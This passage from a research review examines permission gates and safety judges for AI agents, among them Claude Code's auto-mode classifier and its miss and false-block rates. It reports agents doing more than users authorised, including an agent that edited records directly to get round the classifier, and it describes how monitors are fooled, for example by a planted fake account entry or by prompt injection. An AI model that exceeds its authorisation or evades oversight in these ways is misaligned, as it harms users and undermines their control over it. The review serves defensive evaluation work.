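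Their monitor records where each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect (here, sending the auditor a file built from raw rows) and compares it with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The gate blocks the action if the result is "violation" or "unknown". A legitimate file of totals also has raw rows in its history, so the monitor has to account for how the agent derived the file as well as what it was derived from.

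Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violating and 120 benign actions. It detected 38 of 40 violations that were evident from the call itself (95%) and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps (86%). It raised five false alerts on the benign actions.

In these figures, "unknown" counts as a failure to detect, although the gate also blocks those actions. The monitor returned "unknown" for six violations and two benign actions. The gate would therefore let through 7 of 120 violations and block 7 of 120 benign actions (5.8% in each case). All 240 actions are variants of 24 pairs of scripted scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 240 unrelated actions would.

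Full runs with two small open models show what the gate does to the agent's work:

| Agent | Gate | Unsafe effects carried out, of 120 attacked runs | Benign tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

Each agent lost four benign tasks and carried out about 50 fewer unsafe effects. Half of these runs contained an attack. If attacks were rare, the lost benign tasks could outnumber the prevented attacks.

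The monitor's memory accounts for most of its success on the multi-step cases. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without the accumulated record. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, leaving a general warning about sensitive actions, the monitor detected only 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 of 120.

Eighty volunteers also took part in a test of whether the same record helps people who approve an agent's actions. Each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw a full chronological log and 24.2% for those who saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequence. It is uncertain whether the consequence display works better than the log, since the interval runs from 20 percentage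 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Volunteers who saw the consequence display also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those who saw the ordinary prompt (85.8% compared with 91.7%).

### False blocks from rules that are too broad

Gates stop acceptable work for three main reasons: a rule covers more than the harm it is meant to prevent, the gate lacks a fact that would show the action is allowed, or people disagree about what the policy requires. Reddy and colleagues don't explain why their baggage check produced 40 false blocks, so those can't be matched to a reason. Their retail bug was an overly broad rule, as was the draft rule in *NOMOS* that blocked the lookups needed to authenticate a user.

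Breadth is easiest to measure where a gate uses a simple signal in place of the condition that matters. An agent may read a record, think for a while and then act on information that is out of date. A common safeguard is to refuse the action if anything has changed since the agent read the record. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often this stops actions that were still safe. In one of their 16 operations, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot (make it the one in use) after reading that it passed validation. Another process then changes something before the agent's write arrives. They compared three guards:

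| Change before the write | Guard against any change | Guard against a change to the record | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit field in the snapshot's record changes | Block | Block | Allow |
| A note appears elsewhere in the system | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. Zheng and colleagues ran 1,600 trials on a real database, all with harmless changes. The guard that blocks an action after any change stopped all 1,600 actions, the guard that blocks only after a change to the record stopped 80%, and the guard that rechecks the conditions stopped none. None of the three let an unsafe write through when the conditions covered the hazard.

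The 80% reflects the mix of trials in the test. In 1,280 of the 1,600 trials, the harmless change was to the record itself, and this guard blocked all of those actions and no others. A company's rate would depend on how often other processes change the same records. In another test on the real database, 16 processes made changes at random moments. The guard blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

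A narrower rule blocks less good work but protects only against hazards that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside the written conditions, such as an approval that expired before the agent granted a role. The guard that rechecked the written conditions allowed all five unsafe actions. The two broader guards stopped three of them, because those hazards happened to change the record. All three guards missed the other two, in which the relevant fact was in a different table. In one, an agent deleted a file just after another job had begun to rely on it.

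To repair the deletion rule, Zheng and colleagues added a check for such references, but it still failed in every trial in which the other job was recording its reference at the same moment. The check worked in all of those trials once both processes had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion.

### False blocks from missing facts

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, researchers replayed 123 recorded AgentDojo runs, none containing an attack, through a formal monitor with five general rules. Each rule required an approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to someone else. The monitor fired on 36 of the runs (29.3%), a result that Zheng and colleagues cite for comparison with their own figures. The monitor blocked nothing, so this figure estimates how many runs a gate would have interrupted.

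The rules fired so often because they required approvals that the agent had no way to get. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and none of the tools requests or records an approval. A rule against paying without approval therefore becomes a ban on all payments. The monitor fired on 79.2% of benign runs in the banking environment, where the agent's job is to make payments, and on 11.1% in the travel environment. It also fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, but a list of risky action types would have given the same verdicts.

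One banking rule initially fired on every transfer, which affected 11 of 25 benign runs. Letting the rule check the account's earlier records, and fire only if the payee did not appear there, reduced this to 6 runs but also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could then plant a line that looked like an account entry to make a new payee appear familiar, which fooled the rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The trick failed when the rule accepted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, and this fix changed neither detection nor the number of benign runs affected.

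Users often give permission in a form that a gate can't read. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company providing an agent should deposit money and promise that the agent will follow certain rules. If the record of a run shows a breach, the user receives a payment. Because the rules are checked after the run, their errors are false alarms. A gate that applied the same rules to the same facts would make the same errors, but they would be false blocks.

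Across three benchmarks, the system raised false alarms on 22 of 298 runs without a violation (7.4%). Fifteen of the 22 happened because the user had authorised a recipient only in free text. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gives her address in the request. The rule takes its list of permitted recipients from structured data such as existing contacts, and her address isn't there.

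A system can obtain permission in a form that code can check. Hua and colleagues gave agents in τ³-bench, a later release of τ²-bench, an approval tool that records the user's consent to a particular call. With new rules based on these records, the system detected violations in 164 of 274 violating runs, up from 49, and still raised only one false alarm in 53 runs without a violation. However, the agent must ask the user an extra question before each change, even if the user has already explicitly requested it.

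A gate may also detect that a fact it needs is missing. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the event record from their monitor, it returned "unknown" more often. The gate blocked these cases, which lowered the share of benign tasks completed to 76.7%. They suggest sending such cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

### False blocks from ambiguous policies

The other seven false alarms in the insurance study came from rules with more than one reasonable reading. One policy requires an agent to read a document's content before sharing it outside the company. A user asked the agent to share a specific file with an outside colleague, and the agent did so without opening it. This broke the rule as written, but the user had already chosen the file. In another case, a customer moved five reservations from business class to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The coded rule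 required the airline to charge for the extra bags, but the policy doesn't cover bags already on a booking.

Other alarms came from a limit of three identical requests, meant to stop agents stuck in a loop. The coded rule counted every repeat, even when an agent reread a document several times before and after an edit to check its work. Resetting the count after each edit would probably have avoided that alarm. It would not have helped when an agent listed the same files four times with no change in between, which breaks the limit on any literal reading.

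In these cases, the error rate depends on who interprets the policy. Hua and colleagues labeled the runs by majority vote of three language models. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 30 runs from the benchmark that produced five of the seven alarms. They found five violations, only one of which the models had found. The sample included two of the five false alarms, and the reviewers judged that in one of these, the agent that kept rereading its document had broken the rule.

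## How content judges reach a verdict

A content judge may stop the 80-dollar transfer to a stranger that the daily cap let through, because it can read the conversation and find that the customer wanted to pay a landlord. No exact test exists for whether a payment matches what a customer meant, so the judge estimates how likely a mismatch is. Someone has to decide how high that estimate must be before the guard blocks the call.

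### From a proposed action to a verdict

The developer first chooses what the judge reads. Reading only the pending call takes the least compute, but a call that sends 80 dollars to an account number looks the same whether or not the customer asked for it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) uses a judge that compares each call with the user's original request. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard that reads the whole trajectory, including the tool results.

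The judge also needs a standard for what counts as a violation. Some models, such as Llama Guard, learn a fixed list of hazard categories in training. Others read a policy that the operator supplies at run time, so the same action can get different verdicts under different policies. For example, a failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

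Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds on 1,000 recorded interactions, half of which broke the supplied policy. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which received the policy but kept its own hazard categories, missed 74% of the violations and wrongly flagged 8% of the compliant interactions. AdaGuard-8B missed 18% and wrongly flagged 3%. Some of AdaGuard's lead comes from training on examples from the same collection. AdaGuard's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.8% on DynaBench, a test set from another team, where several other models did better.

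A model that checks listed rules for a violation gate reaches its verdict in the same way and makes the same kinds of error.

Once the judge has its input and its standard, it produces a score. Ray asks a general-purpose model for a whole number from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly violating). Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", but *TWGuard* (2026) describes how a developer can get a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first word of its answer. A newer type of product, the decision model, takes a list of questions and returns a probability for each without writing any text.

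To be useful to a guard, these scores only have to be higher for violations than for acceptable actions most of the time. They need not be accurate probabilities. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80 in 100 such actions are violations.

Finally, the guard compares the score with a threshold, blocking the action if the score reaches it and allowing the action otherwise. Some guards have a third option between these two. The model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), for example, can execute the action, refuse it or ask the user. Operators can adapt this model to their tolerance for risk by changing one threshold, but they have to set it by hand, which may take some trial and error.

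### The ROC curve

Suppose a judge scores 14 payments. The four wrong ones get 95, 80, 55 and 30. The ten right ones get 70, 60, 40, 35, 20, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5. Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates:

| Threshold | Wrong payments allowed | Miss rate | Right payments blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
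| 30 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Each row is an operating point, and the full set of operating points is the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable action, with ties counting half. Here the wrong payment scores higher in 34 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

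Two judges with the same AUC can perform differently at the operating point a company needs. Ray therefore recommends stating the requirement as a pair of rates, such as at most 5% misses and at most 10% false blocks.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured the trade-off on 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases such as deletion commands hidden in encoded text. The guard sent every action that scored at or above a threshold to a person. It escalated 26% of the safe actions at a threshold of 35 out of 100, and 88% at a threshold of 10. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all of the safe ones.

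The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Turan treated allowing a prohibited action as 50 times as bad as escalating a safe one, and the best policy under that weighting was to escalate almost everything. A company that considers its worst missed violations only five times as bad as an unnecessary escalation would choose a higher threshold.

The measured curve also depends on who labels the actions. Turan labelled the set alone, then had a language model label it in three roles. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. An escalation that counts as a catch under the cautious reviewer's labels is therefore often a false alarm under the pragmatic reviewer's. These reviewers were simulated, so the figures don't show how much real reviewers would disagree.

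### What no threshold or wrapper can fix

If a judge makes too many errors, a developer may try to improve it by adding logic around the score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, limits how much this can help.

Suppose a guard can recognise two warning signs that never occur together. An unfamiliar payee appears in 20% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones, and an unusual hour appears in 20% of wrong payments and 10% of correct ones. Blocking on either sign alone catches 20% of wrong payments, but blocking on the unusual hour stops five times as many correct ones. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among acceptable actions. It is 10 for the unfamiliar payee and 2 for the unusual hour.

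The best rule blocks on the evidence with the highest likelihood ratio first, then on evidence with lower ratios until the miss rate reaches the target. If always blocking on the last piece of evidence would take the rule past the target, it blocks on that evidence only some of the time, at random. Any other rule with the same miss rate must replace some high-ratio evidence with lower-ratio evidence, so it can't produce fewer false blocks. A threshold on a judge's score is the best use of that score if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio.

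Ray applies the lemma to guards and concludes that, with fixed information, no rule, combination of rules or wrapper can have fewer false blocks at a given miss rate than the best curve for that information allows. A wrapper that receives only the judge's score therefore cannot beat the best curve for that score. It may do better if it can pass the original text to a stronger model, because the first judge probably did not extract all the information in the text.

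New information can change the limit itself. The best possible rule never gets worse with more information, since it can ignore the addition, but a particular judge can get worse because a longer input may distract it. A second judge's score also counts as new information for a wrapper that had only the first. In one of Ray's checks, the average of three judges' scores had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge. The gain is small, and Ray did not test whether it could be due to chance.

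What a guard measures can matter more than the threshold it uses. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined scores based on what influenced a tool call, which can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. The researchers tried every threshold that could change a verdict, and none cleanly separated legitimate calls from unauthorised ones. Low thresholds removed all the false flags in their tests but limited the guard's ability to detect unauthorised calls.

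The Neyman–Pearson limit applies to a single decision. It can't predict the results of whole tasks when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, as it did in Ray's runs with a working agent.

### Twenty-three judges on 132 instructions

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo's instruction strings, counting the 97 user requests as acceptable and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The judges included small open models and large commercial ones, and their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

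A judge's size did not predict its rank. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that Ray had chosen in advance as the reference, had an AUC of 0.813, and no judge was significantly better. The judges may still differ in quality, because with so few texts the comparison could typically detect only differences of about 0.10. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take between 269 and 1,977 texts, depending on which two judges are compared.

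The judges were given isolated instructions, not full tool calls, so they had no indication of who had written each text. An attacker's goal, such as sending money to a certain account, can read exactly like a customer's request, and it is a violation because it came from the attacker. But the judges were prompted to rate how likely the action was to break a safety, security, privacy or similar policy. A low score for a harmless-looking payment may therefore be a sensible response to the prompt and still be wrong by the benchmark's labels.

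The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an AUC of 0.98 on a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, which included clearer cases such as destructive commands. Its AUC on the AgentDojo strings was about 0.81. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as form, so the gap doesn't measure the value of seeing the full call, but it does show that a judge's AUC depends on the cases used to test it. Prompt wording also mattered, mainly for the weakest judge. Across three prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's AUC on AgentDojo ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, while the AUCs of two stronger judges varied by about 0.03.

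### Why a strict miss target can block everything

An operator who wants at most 5% misses has to find a threshold that achieves this on future actions. Ray uses a standard method called conformal calibration. The judge scores a set of known violations, and the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* violations and a target miss rate of δ, the threshold is the score at position

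⌊(*n* + 1) × δ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the result is zero, no score qualifies, and the guard blocks every action.

Ray repeatedly split the AgentDojo texts in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. This left 17 or 18 of the 35 violations for calibration. Even with 18 violations and a 5% target, the formula gives 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. All 23 judges therefore blocked everything, however well they separated the two groups.

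The rounding reflects a limit on what 18 examples can establish. If the operator sets the threshold at the lowest of the 18 scores, a new violation of the same kind has a 1 in 19 chance of scoring below all of them, because it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. That chance is 5.3%, just above the target. With 18 examples, the operator can guarantee 5% only by blocking everything. With 19, the chance would be exactly 1 in 20, and the operator could use the lowest score as the threshold.

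At a 10% target, the formula gives position 1, the lowest score in the calibration half, so a single harmless-looking attack can set the threshold. With Gemma-2-9B, the guard missed 1% of the violations and falsely blocked 78% of the users' requests, with an interval from 66% to 90%. It probably missed so few because the judges gave whole-number scores, which produced ties at the low end. At a 20% target it missed 13.8%, but the upper limit was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the guard met its target.

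More calibration examples remove the rounding problem, but they can't separate violations from acceptable calls when their scores overlap. On the 60 tool calls, also at a 10% target, a guard with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model falsely blocked 58% of acceptable calls, while a guard with the 7-billion-parameter model and the same calibration examples falsely blocked 3%. The larger model more consistently scored violations above acceptable calls.

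Long tasks need far more data. To keep the chance of any violation getting through a 50-call task below 5%, the basic method divides the target by 50, which leaves 0.1% per call and requires at least 999 known violations. Ray also describes a version that avoids this division by calibrating on whole tasks, but it needs complete recordings of tasks that resemble future ones. Both versions guarantee the target only on average over possible calibration sets, and only if future violations resemble those in the set.

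### Llama Guard 3 on harmful text and agent violations

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter version from Meta, using its plain "safe" or "unsafe" answers, which give one operating point per data set:

| Test set | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 assembled tool calls | 15% | 9% |
| 132 AgentDojo instructions | 46% | 10% |

The false-block rate hardly changed, but the miss rate tripled. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match violations by agents. A request to forward a bill is a violation only if the wrong person made it, unlike text that asks for a weapon, which is harmful whoever wrote it. Some of the drop in performance must be due to the difficulty of the AgentDojo strings, since the other judges did worse on them too. But Ray found that judges with a similar or higher AUC offered better operating points on AgentDojo,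 so the missing context doesn't fully explain Llama Guard's result.

### What context adds

To test whether judges use the source of an instruction, Ray built 123 pairs from AgentDojo tasks. Both members of a pair had the same tool call, arguments and instruction text, but the instruction came from the user in the first and from a tool's output in the second. The stated policy allowed only the user to authorise actions, so the second member was always the violation. A judge that read only the call would have to give both members the same score.

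| Judge (Qwen2.5) | Violation scored higher | Tie | Violation scored lower | Share correct, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 56.1% |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 96.7% |

All three models received the information that decided the case, but only the largest used it consistently. A developer who adds context to a weak judge may therefore pay for a longer input and get almost the same verdicts. The test is also easier than real work because the input states the source of the instruction. It measures only which member of each pair scored higher, so a judge could rank every pair correctly and still block both members because both scored above the threshold.

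Missing input makes strong judges equally bad. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, cut long actions off after the first 16 kibibytes. Ten models that had detected every violation in the full actions then each detected only 65.2% of them. Only 20 actions were long enough for this test, but the identical scores suggest that the missed violations were in the text that was cut off.

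Access to the user's request doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. In Shaw's tests with GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the judge that compared each call with the request raised the false-rejection rate to 11.5% of benign tasks without improving security. Only one of the 43 attacks succeeded without a guard, so security had little room to improve, and the test is better evidence of the judge's false blocks than of its misses. Extra context can also contain hostile text, which can raise a judge's miss rate.

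### What a clearer policy adds

A judge can also err because its policy doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Beno, who works for Agent Approve, tested this with a set of rules for coding agents. The study was meant to improve the company's policy engine, so Beno has a commercial interest in the results. The engine sends each proposed action to a decision model along with all the rules, and the model returns a probability for each rule. Ordinary code then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

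The shorter version of each rule was a one-sentence definition. One rule, for example, covers actions that permanently delete files, database records or other stored objects instead of moving them to a recoverable trash. This definition doesn't make clear whether the rule covers deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the developer can easily restore, or writing a script that contains a delete command without running it. The longer version settled such cases with lists of examples and counterexamples. Deleting the package folder counts, but writing the script or doing a dry run doesn't.

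The main test had 1,108 synthetic tool calls, 23 rules that block or ask, and a fixed threshold of 0.5. With the longer rules, recall (the share of violations detected, or one minus the miss rate) rose on all 23 models in the comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. An "unnecessary interruption" is an action that breaks none of the 23 rules but triggers at least one of them. These are some of the results:

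| Model | Recall, definitions only | Recall, with examples | Interruptions, definitions only | Interruptions, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 98.2% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% | 98.5% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| Liquid d1 | 83.9% | 96.8% | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 80.1% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% | 92.5% | 11.9% | 16.3% |

The longer rules reduced both misses and false alarms for Jev and most of the others, which a change of threshold can't do. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had more interruptions than before.

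Errors also add up across rules. With definitions only, Jev wrongly applied a given rule about 2.5% of the time, but it checked each action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt the action. As a result, 77 of the 252 clean actions triggered at least one false alarm, compared with 12 when Jev used the longer rules.

The models relied on more than matching the command names in the examples. When Beno replaced the names with general descriptions, recall changed by half a point or less for the ten strongest models in that test, although it fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Three strong models also did about as well when the same boundaries appeared as ordinary paragraphs, so their gains came from the added information about where the boundary lay. The gains also held on 320 calls from 16 new scenarios, where recall rose for 22 of the 23 models.

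The study's main weakness is its labels. GPT-6 wrote the test cases, and GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them using a rulebook that contained the fuller boundaries. A model given only the one-sentence definition could therefore lose points for a narrower but reasonable reading. Some of the measured gain is better agreement with the rulebook, not better detection of harm. An operator who has already decided where the boundary lies would still want that agreement, and the longer rules provide it cheaply. With them, Jev checked an action against all the rules in a median of 120 milliseconds, at 46 cents per thousand requests.

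The interruption rates are less certain to carry over to real work. They come from a few hundred clean calls, many of which resembled violations because of how the test was designed. A company's mix of commands could produce more or fewer interruptions.

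## Error rates of judges that approve agent actions

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and people who see many of them tend to stop paying close attention. In *auto mode*, a model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic and outside researchers have both measured how often the model is wrong, and their figures differ widely.

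### What auto mode checks

Auto mode allows many tool calls without running a classifier on them. It allows calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first version, checks all other calls, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

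The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages because the agent might argue that the user had already approved something. It also withholds tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. Including both made the classifier do worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Withholding the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

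The classifier doesn't receive tool results. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a job listing or made it up.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, a few exceptions, and a description of which systems the user trusts. The rules cover actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logs, and running production deployments. One exception allows the agent to install packages that the project already declares. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

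Auto mode combines a written list of rules with a judgement about what the user meant. It doesn't judge the quality of the code, so an edit that introduces a bug reaches the project unless a separate correctness monitor catches it.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to approve actions by hand. If no user is present, the process ends.

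### Two stages and the trade between errors

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the call, the model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors with and without this review:

| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | With the review |
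|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two kinds of error moved in opposite directions because the review only examines calls that the filter would block, and can only change a block to an approval. This removes a false block if the call was acceptable and adds a miss if it was dangerous.

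The review prevents the blocking of about 810 acceptable calls in every 10,000. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the review would also let through about one more dangerous call in the same 10,000. Auto mode would hardly be usable without the review, because at a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 acceptable calls on average, compared with 5,000 at the 0.4% rate with the review. The extra misses could still do more harm than the false blocks, since a false block usually leads to one retry and a miss may destroy a database.

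The 17% miss rate is imprecise because the classifier missed about nine of just 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the 0.4% false-block rate include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among calls that the classifier judges is higher.

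In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

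*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) introduces a benchmark that isolates this kind of error. Each scenario keeps the request and the policy fixed and changes only the evidence that someone gave permission. Ray's paired test similarly changed only the source of an instruction.

### The comparison with human approvers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. Once in each session, a prompt showed an obviously harmful command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

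| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers usually do, because they weren't working on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. People catch a larger share of unsafe requests when reviewing is their whole task and such requests are common. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were unsafe, volunteers with an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones.

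Anthropic's study also gives no false-block rate for the testers or for auto mode. The result is good evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands more often than people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic,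 describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of approval work equally well.

At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one block by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work, but the count doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, a session in which it judged 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false block. So Gusto could see this figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous.

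### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also reports two tests by outside companies. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the revised version, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better judgement rather than greater strictness.

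Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence about the classifier, because even with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar automatic reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and about 42 of 720 (5.83%) with the reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

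The software developer Willison (2026) responded to the result of zero in 720 by asking for more independent confirmation. Later in August, the researcher Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026).

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target is not. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine software operations tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they could refer to, and whether they concerned test or production systems.

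For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the agent could change. For example, if the user asked to cancel `job-dev-4812-a`, the agent had to leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the list of permitted items, and a human checker agreed with its labels in 44 of 50 cases.

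| Job | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

More than a third of the actions (93 of 253) never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without a check. The simulation's records of jobs and stored files were themselves project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the record directly. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised.

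The simulation probably exaggerates this gap, because editing a local list wouldn't delete anything on a real storage service. The gap is more serious in projects whose files control live systems, although the command that applies such an edit may still reach the classifier.

The edits explain only part of the high miss rate. Of the 160 actions the classifier judged, it allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%). It was stricter when the prompt concerned production systems. Across all 253 actions, the miss rate was lower for production systems than for test systems (74.7% versus 88.1%), and the false-block rate was higher (34.8% versus 9.2%).

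Auto mode had little effect on the final results. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks (about 38) without any permission checks and 32.8% (about 42) in auto mode. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The difference of four tasks could be due to chance, since each prompt was run only once.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

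Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. The two tests differ in almost everything that determines an error rate:

| | Anthropic's first figures | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions used to count misses | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 142 unauthorised actions in simulated tasks |
| What makes an action bad | An employee refused it or someone flagged it later | It affects an item outside the permitted list |
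| Actions used to count false blocks | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 111 authorised changes |
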